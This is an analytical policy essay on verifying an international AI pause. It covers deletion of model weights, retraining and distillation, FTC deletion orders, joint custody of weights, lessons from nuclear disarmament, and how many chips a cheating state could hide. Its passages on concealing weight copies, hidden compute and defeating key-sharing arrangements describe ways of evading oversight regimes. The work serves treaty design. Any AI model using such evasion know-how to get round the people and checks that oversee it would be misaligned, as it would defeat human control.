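Retraining takes longer and needs many more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 12 days on 100,000 H100s and about 17 weeks on 10,000. Developers would also have to prepare the data and repeat the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, but they have done both before. The cost would hardly stop a government. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites estimates of about $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

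Retraining also gets easier as methods improve. At the lowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, threefold a year, the 17-week run would take less than six weeks a year after the deletion. At the highest, sixtyfold, it would take two days. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, after about four years at the lower rate and just over one year at the higher. Anyone could then lawfully train it again, unless the parties had lowered the ceiling or stopped the research that improves methods.

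Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, which people can collect while the original is still running. Customers and competitors may already have many of these answers, and an order to delete weights does not cover them. According to the September 2026 proposal for setting a pause by breakout time, distillation quickly and cheaply brings competitors to within one or two model generations of the leaders, and Chinese companies have relied on it heavily. A government that expected to sign a deletion agreement could also have its best model write training material during the negotiations. After the deletion, though, nobody can collect more answers, so rivals that depended on them would have to do more of their own research.

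### The open-weight floor

Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An owner who deletes a closed model can still use the best open-weight model, so the deletion removes only the capability that the closed model had beyond the open one, and removes none if the closed model was no better.

That floor is close to the frontier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its capabilities index, the ECI, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

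Other measurements put open models further behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts the ECI gap at roughly three to seven months since the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It cautions that the index uses simple set-ups, without the programming tools that developers train their models to use. These figures suggest that deletion would set the leaders back four to eight months, and perhaps more in some fields.

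If companies keep publishing stronger weights at the present pace, an open-weight model will match a deleted one within months, so a deletion agreement would also have to stop new releases. Mutual deletion would be unequal as well, because a country that has kept its best models closed would lose its lead over one whose best models are already public and would remain available.

### Destroying the strongest models

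The September 2026 proposal recommends deletion even though it accepts that deletion cannot push anyone below the floor. Its author's instinct is to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The proposal argues that GPT-6 probably cannot improve itself without human help but would greatly speed up research toward a model that can.

The author estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away and that open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leaders. If a cheater took as long as the industry did to repeat those last six to eight months of progress, deletion would raise the breakout time from 12–24 months to 18–32 months. The target is 24–36 months, so deletion alone would reach it only if the more optimistic estimates were right. Otherwise, tighter limits on chips would have to make up the difference. A cheater with few chips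 would take longer than the industry did to repeat the work, though one that had kept its notes might take less time.

The added training time also depends on how far away the dangerous capability is. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a gap of 8 ECI points corresponds to about 3.4 times as much compute. If the deleted model counts as one unit of compute, the best open-weight model counts as about 0.29. The next table shows how much training a cheater would still have to do, assuming it can build on whichever model it has.

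| Compute needed for the dangerous capability | Still needed if the strongest model is kept | Still needed after deletion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (the deleted model is itself dangerous) | 0 | 0.71 | From nothing to most of a training run |
| 2 units | 1 | 1.71 | 71% |
| 10 units | 9 | 9.71 | 8% |

Deletion therefore adds much training time only if the model is already dangerous or nearly so. A government would also be most tempted to keep a copy of such a model. The table leaves out how much a strong model helps researchers, which was the author's main reason for deleting GPT-6. That help could matter even when the danger is further off.

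### Deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019, for reasons unrelated to arms control. It first ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data deceptively, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. Wilf-Townsend explains that a model survives the deletion of its training data, so a company that deletes only the data can keep what it gained from them.

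The best-documented case is Everalbum, which trained face recognition on pictures that customers had stored in its app, Ever. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete every model it had developed even partly from those pictures. Everalbum then had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and submit a compliance report a year later. FTC staff could demand records within ten days, interview employees who agreed to it, and pose as customers. The order did not require an outside expert to search the company's computers. It also let the company keep anything that another law or a court required it to keep, such as evidence for a lawsuit, if it declared this.

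By the time of that report, Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, which confirms that the company had submitted the required statements on time. The FTC agreed to publish the report after a privacy group requested it, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. According to the compliance report, the company was still selling face recognition that ranked among the best in the world, trained on public datasets, pictures of its employees and images it had bought. Everalbum had to give up particular models, but it could still make others.

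In 2022 a similar order applied to Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from data they had collected illegally, according to the Justice Department. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), nobody had accused Kurbo of training a model on the data. A company in that position could delete no models and still truthfully swear that it had complied.

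In April 2026 the face-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid. It told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai received the photos in 2014, so it had twelve years to make or share copies, though it said it had not passed the data to anyone. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid did not order any deletion. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* suggests that the agency may be losing interest in deletion orders. By 2025 no court had ruled on such orders, according to Wilf-Townsend.

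In each case, the FTC relied on the company's own word. That has some value inside one country, where an official who lies under oath can go to prison and a former employee can report the lie, but no court could prosecute a rival government for perjury. Interviews with engineers might work better between countries, because a government that secretly keeps a model needs people to run it. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers to check compliance with research bans, and inspectors could ask the same people about old weights.

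### Keeping old models on purpose

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and to be able to make old models available again. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also gives reasons that have little to do with rivalry between states. Users become attached to particular models, researchers want to study them, and the company thinks retirement might affect the models' own welfare.

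If an agreement required Anthropic to delete a released model, the company would have to break its promise to preserve the model's weights. If the agreement exempted archived copies, a government that wanted to break out could seize an intact copy and have the model running within days.

### When deletion still helps

Deletion works best soon after training, while few copies exist. If inspectors had a 99% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, they would destroy all of them 95% of the time with five copies but only 37% of the time with a hundred. A model that a company has used only internally, on a few well-guarded machines, is a much better candidate for deletion than one running in data centres around the world. Barnett notes that authorities might stop weights from spreading further if only a limited group has them, although checking that nobody has made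 another copy would still be extremely difficult.

Strong security before the deletion matters as much as the deletion itself, because deleting a model doesn't remove copies that have already been stolen. Deletion also protects against future theft, since a criminal group or a third country can't steal weights that their owner has really destroyed, whether or not the rival government believes they are gone.

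Any copy of the model that remains is less useful when chips are scarce. A party with a hidden copy and 16 chips can use it for a narrow task, such as getting advice on a weapon. Automating AI research would probably take far more chips, which are hard to get under an agreement that monitors large clusters. A shortage of chips also slows retraining, which would otherwise undo even a complete deletion within months.

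The parties would have to delete more than the final weights. Checkpoints from late in the training run are nearly as useful, and so are a strong model's saved answers, which can be used for distillation. The training data, logs and code would let a team repeat the run without working out its details again. *Unlearning at Scale* also points to the optimizer state, the record the training program uses to decide how to adjust each weight. With the weights and this record, a developer can continue training exactly where it stopped. Each additional item the parties delete makes retraining take longer, but it is also one more thing that someone can secretly copy beforehand.

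Governments could try to remove only the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this technique, called unlearning, could be ready in one to five years, and describes current versions as insufficient. Unlearning may be impossible for advanced models if the dangerous knowledge is too closely tied to useful knowledge. Even if it worked, a party could keep a copy of the original weights.

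### Joint custody

Two governments could also store their strongest models under joint control instead of deleting them, but no detailed proposal for this seems to exist. Mowshowitz makes the nearest suggestion in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He wants others to take over Anthropic's archive if the company disappears and keep the weights until it is safe to release them.

Instead of deleting its model, each country could encrypt the weights, store the file in a vault that both sides monitor, and give its rival one of the two parts of the key. Neither country could then decrypt either file alone, and neither would see the other's model. The JCPOA similarly placed Iran's spare centrifuges in monitored storage. But a country could keep another copy of its weights and run it elsewhere, which is impossible with a stored centrifuge. Monitoring the vault would confirm the location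 of only one copy, so it would not reassure a suspicious rival any more than deletion would.

Storing model weights in a vault instead of deleting them mainly helps a party that keeps its word. If both countries delete their best models but one secretly keeps a copy, the cheater can run its model again within hours, while the honest side needs perhaps one to six months to retrain. If the honest side's weights were in a vault, it could have them back within days of discovering the breach. Misjudging the rival would then do much less harm, which might persuade a government to give up a model that it would never agree to destroy.

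The hard part is deciding who can open the vault. If either country can open it alone, the reversal time falls to days and the limit does little more than reveal when someone breaks it. If both must agree, a cheater can refuse to hand over its part of the key just when the honest side needs it. A neutral third party could hold a spare key and release it after a proven breach, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as proof, and a powerful country might pressure the key holder. A country could also defeat the arrangement by secretly recording the whole key before handing over a part.

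Custody therefore works better for models that could help build something dangerous than for models that are already dangerous. If a model is already dangerous, one hidden copy is enough to cause harm, and the honest side gains little protection from being able to recover its own copy. Barnett would control the chips that run hidden copies, either by detecting forbidden work or by checking that the chips run only approved models. But these checks would have to cover every small cluster able to run the model, so he thinks never training such a model would be far easier.

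## Know-how that remains after a ban

A country that deleted its best models and sealed its chips could still employ the people who built the models. They would remember which methods worked and could start again as soon as they had chips to use. They would also have papers and code recording those methods, many of them public. Any model the agreement let them keep could explain published techniques, write code and suggest experiments. Published methods cannot be recalled, but a team loses skills it does not practise, and the knowledge in a model lasts as long as someone keeps the weights. How fast each kind of know-how fades or spreads affects both breakout time and the time a party needs to regain what it gave up.

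### What bomb-makers had to relearn

Nuclear disarmament raises the same problem, and the common view is that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, write that no disarmament is irreversible in a purely technical sense, because a state that accepts the costs can always rebuild. They think a state can close its weapons institutes fairly easily but can hardly erase what the staff know.

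MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, disputes part of this in a chapter that he and Graham Spinardi first published in 1995. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by practice, often beside someone who already has it. The physics of nuclear weapons is explicit and mostly public. But if designing and testing stopped for perhaps two generations, the tacit knowledge could disappear with the last people who had it. A state could still build a bomb from the surviving documents, but it would have to reinvent much of the work.

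None of the later bomb programmes in this table was faster than the first, according to MacKenzie's dates. If documents were enough, copying a bomb should take much less time than inventing one.

| Programme | Start | First bomb | Years | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's diagram and description of the American bomb |
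| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty scientists who had worked on the American project |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Physicists who had helped produce bomb material but had not designed bombs |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training, a reactor and some shredded design notes |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. In late 1944, British planners expected a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952, the British programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The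 bomb it produced differed from the Nagasaki design.

More recent programmes had trouble too. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested bomb design, yet Pakistan took several years to master it. Iraq bought precision equipment from Western companies and worked on a bomb from the mid-1970s until 1991 without finishing one. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in an air raid in 1981, but Iraq also lacked skilled staff.

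MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who said that computer programs had not replaced experienced judgement. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, reviewed 150 to 200 reports a month on each weapon system about scratched or nicked parts, and decided which ones mattered. By 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

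Some of that judgement can weaken in much less than two generations. The United States stopped nuclear testing for three years from 1958. Staff recalled growing more confident in their computer models during those years, especially after some senior colleagues left. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

The evidence has gaps. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie cannot separate that time from the time spent on design. Many of the designers he interviewed opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress judgement, although the minority who favoured a ban agreed that judgement was important. Skill also seems to have mattered less in moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs, since three of the four countries that followed the United States made that move faster than it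 had.

*How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in the magazine Nautilus, describes an American experiment in which Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and gave them only unclassified technology. They produced a design, which suggests that people can recreate some weapons know-how without earlier experience. But they did not have to build the bomb, which is the stage where most national programmes struggled.

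MacKenzie lists reasons not to overstate the argument. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which helps a new programme a lot. France had thought the task was beyond any country but a superpower until Britain succeeded in 1952. A state can also find relevant skills in its civilian nuclear industry or among makers of conventional explosives. And no one can rule out a crude bomb that takes far less skill than the ones national programmes built. He compares tacit knowledge to friction because it slows rebuilding and gives other governments more time to notice it. Lost skills therefore lengthen the reversal time of disarmament, but Mayhew and colleagues are still right that a determined state could rebuild.

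### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, it made six bombs, stopped the programme in 1989, and also took apart the equipment for making them. The bombs were gun-type, a simpler design than the one the Soviet and British teams had copied. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention the programme as one that took short cuts. The programme was small and secret, but American intelligence followed it in some detail.

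In 2004 the Carnegie Endowment estimated that South Africa still had about 330 kg of weapons-grade uranium under IAEA inspection, and another 55 kg enriched to 80%. NTI estimates that each South African bomb had contained 50 to 60 kg of highly enriched uranium, so the weapons-grade stock could have supplied about six more. To rearm, the government would have had to seize this material in front of the inspectors and rebuild its workshops, but it could have skipped enrichment, the slowest part of the work.

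The weapons staff also stayed, at least at first. A Nautilus Institute (2012) study of the risk that former weapons staff might help other countries cites observers who thought the danger of South African bomb-makers selling their services was "not insignificant". A weapons programme's know-how can therefore spread to other countries even as it is being lost at home.

Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats disarmament as taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. By that standard South Africa removed only part of the system, because it kept the uranium and skills would have faded only slowly. It probably mattered more that the government no longer wanted the bomb. Mayhew and colleagues likewise think that lasting disarmament depends on keeping states from having a reason to rearm, which they call perhaps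 the hardest part.

### What AI teams would forget

Weapons laboratories never managed to write down everything a factory needed to produce an identical bomb. MacKenzie quotes weapons specialists who say that batches of material vary and that workers learn to fill gaps in the specifications. AI developers come much closer to a complete record. The code that trains a model is itself the instructions, and copies of it are exact. With the code, data and logs, a new team could repeat most of a training run without having met the original team. Much of the basic method is also public, including the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017.

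For the largest runs, developers still need judgement to choose the data, keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and decide whether an odd early result is a warning or noise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes in its notes an estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI. Luan said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a leading model. This is one executive's opinion, and trust is not quite the same as ability, but it suggests a group not much larger than the American bomb designers of 1995.

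AI engineers' skills would probably last longer under a ban than bomb designers' skills would without testing. The MIRI draft agreement would still let people train models below its ceiling and run older ones, so many engineers would stay in practice. They would be in a similar position to the reactor engineers whose skills MacKenzie thinks a bomb programme could use. AI engineers also learn quickly from mistakes, because they can try most ideas on a small model and see the result within days. They would be most likely to lose experience with problems that appear only in the largest training runs.

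A pause of two or three years would not be long enough for most of this know-how to fade. Nearly everyone who had built the banned models would still be working, and many would still be in AI. The American testing break suggests that a government should worry more about who leaves than about how much time passes. If an agreement closed the leading laboratories and their staff took other jobs, a cheater would have to bring the right people back together, and rivals might notice them moving. If the laboratories stayed open for permitted work, the old teams could return to the banned work almost immediately.

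The biggest difference from the nuclear case is that AI models can assist with the research. MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human skill into machines. Since then, developers have trained models on vast records of human work, and the models have learned some skills that nobody wrote down as rules. Anthropic found that one of its models often made better research decisions than human researchers. Such decisions depend on judgement, which the weapons designers thought no program could replace.

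If that result holds up, a country that kept such a model would keep some of its researchers' judgement after they retired. It could also run many copies at once, or give copies to an ally that had never trained a large model. This would remove part of the friction that MacKenzie describes, if the country has enough chips to run the copies and test the ideas they produce.

A model may know little about methods that its developer kept secret and left out of the training data, and it cannot repair a cooling system or negotiate for chips. Iraq had good equipment but too few people who could use it, so how its experience applies here depends on what the model can do. A model that only answers questions would be more equipment for such a programme, while one that runs experiments by itself would supply some of the missing staff. The more a permitted model can do alone, the less a government should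 rely on the other side's teams losing their skills.

### How fast better methods lower the bar

Know-how can also keep growing under a ban. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the training time for a given capability falls by a factor of r^t after t years.

Estimates of r differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) puts it at about 3. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. MIRI's estimate from the same month is between 16 and 60, but it measures how quickly compute requirements fall for catching up with an earlier leading model.

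Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at models trained between 2012 and 2023, and at how much training compute they needed to predict text to a fixed standard. Their estimate mostly captures improvements in the first stage of training and leaves out much of what follows. MIRI's figure compares the compute used for a leading model with that used for a later model that matches it. The later developer knows that the target can be reached, has better data, and can often train on the leading model's answers, so MIRI's figure includes advantages the first developer lacked. The shortage of data on compute probably helps explain Epoch AI's wide range.

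The table shows what each rate would mean for a cheater with 10,000 hidden H100s, the low end of what Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could hide. It assumes a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today and MIRI's figures for chip speed and utilisation.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after two years | Training time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^27 | 3.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^26 | 19 weeks |
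| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^25 | 5 weeks |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^24 | 5 days |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 8 hours |

The catch-up rates in the last two rows are for estimating how soon a party could rebuild a model that it had deleted. They should not be used for a capability that no model has yet reached, because there would be nothing to catch up with. For a first superintelligence, a rate of 3 or 6 is more suitable. Even for rebuilding, 16 to 60 is probably too high if the parties have deleted the leading models and nobody can collect their answers any more.

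All of these rates also come from years in which companies were adding chips and researchers quickly. One participant in the online debate over Plan A guesses that about 90% of progress in methods depends on compute. If a freeze on chips stopped that 90%, a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to about 12%, and the 3.2-year run would still take about two and a half years after a two-year pause. Another participant, who would limit the supply of chips and let research continue slowly, thinks that in many cases this alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Neither participant offered data. Because the length of a pause depends heavily on such guesses, they would be worth testing before anyone relied on them.

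### Ban the research, publish it or keep it secret

Because better methods make a fixed compute ceiling less effective, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, published with the MIRI book, outlines possible restrictions on research into better ways of building leading models, training across scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An international agency would class each activity as either banned or controlled, with controlled activities allowed to continue under monitoring.

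Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The ban on teaching and supervision goes further than secrecy would. If MacKenzie is right that tacit skills pass from one person to another, this part of the ban would stop today's experts from training successors, though the effect would take many years to show. The text does not cover methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts, so people could still get more out of existing models.

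Inspectors would interview former researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. This is more practical if only about 150 people can lead a large project. But a government that wants to cheat controls its own researchers, and a small team is much harder to find than a building full of chips. As models supply more of the necessary skills, a secret project also needs fewer people, and monitoring researchers becomes less useful.

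A ban on AI papers also faces a legal objection in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech, including most scientific publication. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The notes in the treaty text explain that the government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never had the chance to decide whether such information can be treated as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. According to MacKenzie, the attempt also backfired, because it drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm parts of it. A student helping the magazine's supporters then found a technical report on weapons design, declassified by mistake, in the public stacks of the Los Alamos library. A ban on AI papers would cover many more people than the weapons rules did, and much of the field is already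 public.

Under Plan A, by contrast, research would continue more slowly and companies would publish their new algorithms. Publication keeps the two countries level, since neither can build up a private stock of better methods from its declared laboratories. It also lets outside experts check how dangerous a method is, but it gives every method to countries and groups that never joined the agreement.

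One critic in the discussion of Plan A argues that open publication has driven most progress in AI and that stopping it should be the main goal. He notes that the United States has restricted what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War. He would require researchers to hold a security clearance, and would have Chinese officials work inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds about three months to the follower's initial catch-up time, which gives the general idea some support.

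Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety claims. He said he was open to the tougher approach if governments wanted it and someone found a way to limit the harm.

Another participant raised a problem with sharing secrets between two governments. If their researchers discovered a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on a small number of chips, either government could use it on hidden machines without the other noticing. The critic accepted that this would be very dangerous and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only Washington and Beijing had the method. In his view, the benefit of secrecy is the delay before anyone finds such a method. But publication would make the problem worse, because everyone else would have the method too. The objection is strongest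 as an argument against allowing the research at all.

A research ban has the opposite weakness, because a cheater might be the only one with better methods. In a hypothetical example, two countries pause for two years, and then one starts training a model on 10,000 hidden H100s to reach a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. The other responds by racing to the same capability on 100,000 declared chips. If both could use published methods that had become three times as efficient each year, the cheater would need 19 weeks and the honest country about two, so the honest country would have to discover the breach within 17 weeks. If research had been banned but the cheater had secretly continued it at half the speed, the cheater would need 56 weeks and the honest country, using the old methods, would need 17, leaving 39 weeks to discover the breach.

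On these numbers, a broken ban is still better than open publication, but one lucky discovery could reverse that. If the secret team had also found a sevenfold improvement, about as large as the transformer's, its training run would take less than eight weeks. It would then finish before the honest side even if both started on the same day.

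## Hidden chips and the depth of cuts

A secret project needs chips as well as methods, and its advantage from them depends partly on how many chips the other side has kept. If 100 million H100-equivalents are openly used for AI research, half a million undeclared ones add 0.5%. If the parties have cut the permitted stock to 1 million, the same hidden chips add 50%. A deeper cut can therefore leave a country that complies more exposed to one that cheats. Nuclear strategists had the same worry about giving up the last few bombs.

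### The last few bombs

Suppose two states have a thousand warheads each and one of them hides ten more. The other could still destroy it in retaliation, so the extra ten change very little. If both have promised to keep none, a state that hides ten is the only one with nuclear weapons.

In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that disarmed states would still know how to make weapons, so deterrence would depend on how fast each could rearm. The danger would be greatest if a small head start could decide the outcome. The political scientist Charles Glaser made a similar case against abolishing nuclear weapons in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). He argued that states with large, well-protected arsenals can ignore small changes in a rival's forces, but in a disarmed world the first state to rearm could gain a large advantage.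 Each state would fear the others' preparations, and an ordinary crisis could set off a race to rebuild.

The writer Jonathan Schell had already offered a reply in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that "blueprint would deter blueprint", because a government tempted to cheat would know that its rivals could rebuild their weapons too. But in *A World without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Schelling expected many countries to keep plans to rebuild at short notice and to strike their rivals' facilities first. He called the result "a nervous world", in which any war could turn nuclear.

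Schell's reply works if the honest state can rebuild before the cheater can stop it. This is hard to do with bombs, because a few hidden ones could destroy the places where the rebuilding happens. A cheater with hidden chips first has to use them to make a model powerful enough to stop the rebuilding, and meanwhile the honest side can start using its own chips again. The threat to rebuild should therefore deter cheating better with chips than with bombs, provided the honest side has enough chips left to catch up.

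### What a cut does to the race

The figures of 100 million and 500,000 come from the Plan A scenario, in which the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000. Epoch AI estimates that the world has around 20 million H100e of AI computing power today.

The next table assumes that a cheater starts a training run of 10^28 FLOP on 500,000 hidden H100s. The honest country does nothing until it discovers the breach, then starts the same run on its permitted chips. The cheater needs about 33 weeks to finish, using Scher and colleagues' figures for chip speed and utilisation. The last column compares the two countries' research speeds, using Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed.

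| Honest country's permitted H100s | Hidden chips as a share of these | Honest country's training time | Latest it can discover the breach and still finish first | Honest country's research speed relative to the cheater's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5% | 28 hours | Week 33 | 14× |
| 10 million | 5% | 12 days | Week 32 | 4.5× |
| 1 million | 50% | 17 weeks | Week 17 | 1.4× |
| 500,000 | 100% | 33 weeks | At once | 1× |
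| 100,000 | 500% | 3.2 years | Too late from the start | 0.4× |

Cutting from 100 million permitted chips to 10 million shortens the honest country's warning by less than two weeks. Cutting from 10 million to 1 million shortens it by another fifteen weeks, and at 500,000 there is no warning left. If h is the number of hidden chips and P the number of permitted ones, the warning equals the cheater's training time multiplied by 1 − h/P.

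The first tenfold cut reduces the honest country's advantage in research speed from fourteenfold to 4.5-fold but hardly changes its position in a training race. If a breakout consists mostly of research, the parties should become cautious much earlier than if it consists mostly of training.

Cuts also protect both countries against an open breach. A government with 100 million permitted chips that openly broke the agreement could finish the run in 28 hours, too fast for almost any response. With 1 million permitted chips and another 500,000 hidden, it would need 11 weeks. A deep cut therefore makes hidden chips more valuable but declared chips much less dangerous, and neither effect alone determines whether the cut makes the countries safer.

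### How many chips could stay hidden

Plan A estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute out of the agreement when the deal starts (80% interval), without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins a competent diversion a year before the deal. The median is 1.5 million H100e, which is about 0.75% of the scenario's world total of 200 million and three times as many as the scenario's secret project has. The estimate does not account for the chance that inspectors find some of the chips later.

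Alexander reports a companion estimate that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in very large data centres and sales records would help to trace the rest. Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres. The remaining 1% includes laptops and small companies' servers, which nobody has hidden and would be hard to combine into one project.

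Inspectors could account for nearly all the world's chips and still miss a large share of one country's. Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, but China has only a small part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, a tenth of the present world total. If inspectors had accounted for 98.6% of the world's compute and all the missing chips were Chinese, they would have accounted for only 86% of China's compute.

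The same report estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3.3% of world compute, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because chips missing from American export records may still be running in ordinary data centres that China would have to declare. But it shows how much Plan A's estimate depends on declarations and inspections finding the chips that export controls missed.

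Public information is much too incomplete for this task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that these were only 10–20% of the AI supercomputers in existence. Governments know more than the public, and chip sellers know more still, but nobody has yet tested whether a joint inspection could raise coverage to 98.5%.

### Would a hidden project need a decade?

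Alexander says the Plan A team calculated that a hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A reader of the scenario found this baffling. The pause begins when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence, and the secret project seems to need until about 2044 to finish that year's work, even though everyone else has to publish their methods. A team member replied that progress depends heavily on compute and the project has very little.

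Gan's rule for research gives a rough check. If 100 million chips would need a year, 500,000 chips have one two-hundredth of the compute and would work about 14 times more slowly, which fits the team's answer of "more than a decade". But the result depends heavily on the size of the hidden stock. The same work would take about 22 years with 200,000 chips, the bottom of Plan A's range, about eight years with the median of 1.5 million, and about six with 2.8 million, the top of the range. "More than a decade" therefore holds for the project in the story but probably not for the team's median estimate of what China could hide. The rule leaves out methods the project copies and help from AI models, both of which would shorten these times, and chip failures, which would lengthen them.

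The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth it. One of its readers objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed. This is a good reason for China to sign, but China would also get the slowdown if it complied. Whether it also cheats depends on what it would lose if the Americans found out. If it expected only a diplomatic protest, it might cheat even for a small chance of success.

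Another reader worried about what 1.5 million hidden chips could do with a better method. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If someone discovered how to use the chips as efficiently as a brain, they could match more than a million brains. A member of the team replied that sudden discoveries of methods that need far less compute than the leaders use have been rare, and that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like systems. That is a fair argument for a forecast of a few years, but a weaker one for ten or fifteen. Alexander warns that as chips and methods steadily improve, someone could eventually train a dangerous AI on academic hardware, which would make a deal between countries that don't trust each other impossible.

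Kokotajlo makes a more general argument against fearing small projects. Anyone who thinks a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should also think the big declared projects could do it in a few months. If AI progress is slow and needs a lot of compute, it is easy to govern, and if a small cluster is enough, the present race is already more dangerous than any hidden project. This argument holds as long as the declared projects are free to advance. Plan A lets them advance just fast enough to stay ahead of a possible secret rival. In a complete halt, they would have to restart after the breach was discovered, and by then they might have few chips to do it with.

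The team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects throughout the writing and that it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them. It lists covert projects among the subjects most in need of further work.

### Shallow cuts and deep ones

Plan A deals with hidden chips by shrinking their share of the total. If the parties kept new chips under control, the compute growth projected in the scenario would reduce a hidden share of 0.75% to less than 0.01% by 2033. But if the deal failed and the two countries destroyed the new chips, the hidden share would return to roughly its original level.

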